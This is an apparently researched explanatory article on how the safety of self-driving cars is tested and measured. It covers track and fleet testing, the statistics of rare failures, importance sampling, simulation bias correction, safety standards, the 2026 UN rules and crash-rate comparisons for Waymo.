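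Track tests use a car's real sensors, brakes and tyres, with a dummy as the pedestrian. Euro NCAP's *AEB LSS VRU Test Protocol*, which covers emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists, specifies the dummies and the weather conditions. UNECE, the UN body that sets international vehicle rules, specifies track and public-road tests for automated lane keeping. Track tests can show that a car brakes too late or that its lidar fails to detect a dark coat at 40 metres. But each test takes time to set up, and a developer who knows it in advance can tune the car to pass.

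Supervised driving on public roads exposes the car to situations nobody planned, such as an unusual trailer or a police officer waving traffic through. A human can intervene, but engineers then have to estimate in simulation what would have happened otherwise. Supervision can also fail, as it did in Tempe.

Only the fleet in service drives in the full mix of roads, weather and people without a human driver, whose interventions would hide what the car would have done. New kinds of failure can also hurt the public at this stage. A company notices only the failures it looks for. A crash triggers the car's sensors, but driving through a closed lane without crashing may trigger nothing. A useful monitoring system therefore has to search for near misses and broken rules, and count the encounters that the cars handled correctly.

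### How many encounters are enough

Suppose a car fails in a fraction p of its encounters with debris. The probability that it gets through n independent encounters without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is below 5%, a clean record would be a surprise, so the largest p that fits the record at 95% confidence solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. To show that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters, a company needs 30,000 encounters without a failure. If it has one failure along the way, the requirement rises to about 47,000.

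The truck's 2,000 runs without a collision show only that its failure rate is below about 0.15% in that scene, with those random errors. A vehicle that completes 20 test-track passes without failing could still fail about 14% of the time.

A car that meets debris in its lane once every 500 miles would have to drive 15 million miles to have 30,000 encounters. The 30,000 figure also assumes that every encounter has the same chance of failure. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that software updates and changing surroundings can break this assumption. A record of 30,000 encounters in Phoenix sunshine is weak evidence of how a car will perform on a snowy night, and a major update may make the old record irrelevant.

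Zhao and colleagues show that staging difficult scenarios isn't always better than waiting for them to occur. Suppose a fault affects only one of 100 types of scenario, and a team divides its tests equally among all 100. The team will probably find the fault sooner than it would by driving at random if that type makes up less than 1% of ordinary driving, and later if the type is more common than that.

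The faults that staged tests find may also matter less. An old study of IBM software found that over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing many faults therefore doesn't show that a car has become much safer.

### Importance sampling

A tester can concentrate on dangerous situations and still estimate the real failure rate by correcting for the extra attention. Let p(x) be the probability of meeting situation x in real driving and q(x) the probability of choosing it for a test. After N tests, the estimate is

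failure rate ≈ (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if the car failed in test i and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose the sun is low behind the debris in one encounter in 1,000, and the car fails in 10% of those encounters and never otherwise. Its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If half of 1,000 tests use low sun, about 50 will fail. Each failure gets a weight equal to the real frequency of low sun divided by its frequency in the tests, which is 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The typical error of this estimate is about 14%. Matching that accuracy with random encounters would take over 500,000 tests.

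Testing only in low sun reduces the number of tests needed just as much when the car passes every one. Thirty low-sun tests without a failure put the failure rate in low sun below about 10%. Low sun occurs in one encounter in 1,000, so the overall rate would be below 1 in 10,000, a bound that would otherwise take 30,000 tests to establish.

That conclusion depends on the car never failing in other light. If one of the 500 ordinary tests in the first example had failed, it would have had a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, and raised the estimate from 0.0001 to 0.0021. Ruling out such failures takes many ordinary tests, so the method reduces testing only to the extent that the team already knows which conditions cause failures.

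*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states formally that the tests must be able to reach every situation in which the system fails. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that when there are several separate kinds of failure, the method can miss the less likely ones and give a biased estimate.

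The tester must also know how common each situation is. If low sun is ten times as common as assumed, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. There may be no sensible probability to assign to a deliberate attack, since the attacker decides how often it happens.

Simulated tests add the simulator's own bias. More runs give a more precise figure for the simulated car, but they don't bring that figure any closer to the real one. *Sim2Val* corrects for this with pairs of real and simulated drives through the same scene. If F is the real result and G the simulated one, the estimate is

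average F in the pairs − β · (average G in the pairs − average G in all simulations)

where β reflects how closely G follows F. For the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections, 138 pairs and several hundred more simulations gave as precise an answer as 807 real drives. But every drive has a closest distance, whereas 138 drives will probably contain no crash at all. The method would therefore help much less with rare failures.

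### What the standards require

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the neural network processing its images labels an armchair as road. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger such errors, reduce the risk from the conditions they find, and argue that any they have missed are rare enough.

The standard does not cover attacks. Other standards do, chiefly ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), which requires manufacturers to list what an attacker could target, rate the possible harm and the difficulty of each attack, and decide how to respond. Manufacturers must also watch for new threats after the cars are on the road. ISO/SAE 21434 sets out a process and does not specify, for example, how many false laser points a lidar must withstand.

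Some failures involve both sensor noise and spoofing, but a team that tests noise under one standard and spoofing under the other might never test them together. FusionRipper, the satellite-spoofing attack, worked when ordinary sensor noise had made the car's position estimate uncertain.

To meet UL 4600 (third edition, 2023), a developer must produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The standard lists the topics the safety case must address but sets no pass mark for driving. In the United States, none of these standards is mandatory for self-driving cars.

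The UN rules of June 2026 take a similar approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). There are two texts. One is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and is numbered 185 according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries such as the United States can write into their own law.

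GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the Global Technical Regulation as requiring a safety case; virtual, track and road tests; and reporting after deployment. UN News reports that manufacturers must also pass audits of their safety management, fit the cars with data recorders and show that their simulators are credible. The law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), notes that the regulation sets no single performance threshold.

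Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026 because the six-month objection period runs until late January 2027. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that neither text covers driver assistance, so Tesla's supervised system falls outside them.

Much will depend on how strictly authorities judge the evidence. A safety case can account for a hazard that no fixed test anticipated, but a large number of simulated miles can also make a weak case look convincing. In a 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues write that researchers still need to turn such requirements into measurable limits on how far a simulator may differ from reality. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation FIA calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation of this technology".

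### Crash rates and what they average out

The best overall evidence on driverless cars in service is favourable. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same places, using data from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes.

| Area | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
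|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin (small sample) | 4% higher |

Companies had to report even minor scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore used their judgement to keep only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Of 736 crashes involving automated cars from all companies, 22% qualified, including 64 involving driverless Waymo cars. The estimated reduction was 68%, which only a large error would eliminate. Chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 59% to 75%, and a stricter or looser standard for what people report would change the estimate further.

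Fifty million miles is too few to compare death rates. Even with no deaths, the 3/n rule would only put the rate below 6 per 100 million miles, while the US average is a little over 1. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

The study period also ended before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public and before the failures in floods and closed lanes in 2026. But such failures might have changed the result very little. Human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over 50 million miles, compared with Waymo's 64. If a software fault had caused ten more Waymo crashes, the reduction would have been 63% instead of 68%. The closed-lane failures caused no collisions, so they would not have changed the count.

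A crash rate averaged over all miles gives little weight to conditions that cars rarely encounter. Suppose a car encounters a flooded road once in ten million miles and drives into the water half the time. That would add 0.05 incidents per million miles to a crash rate of 1.28, an increase of about 4%, even though the car is dangerous whenever a road floods. Every car in the fleet runs the same software, so a single storm can produce many such incidents in one night. To detect the fault, a regulator would need to know how many flooded roads the cars had encountered. Neither the federal crash reports nor Waymo's published mileage figures include that number.
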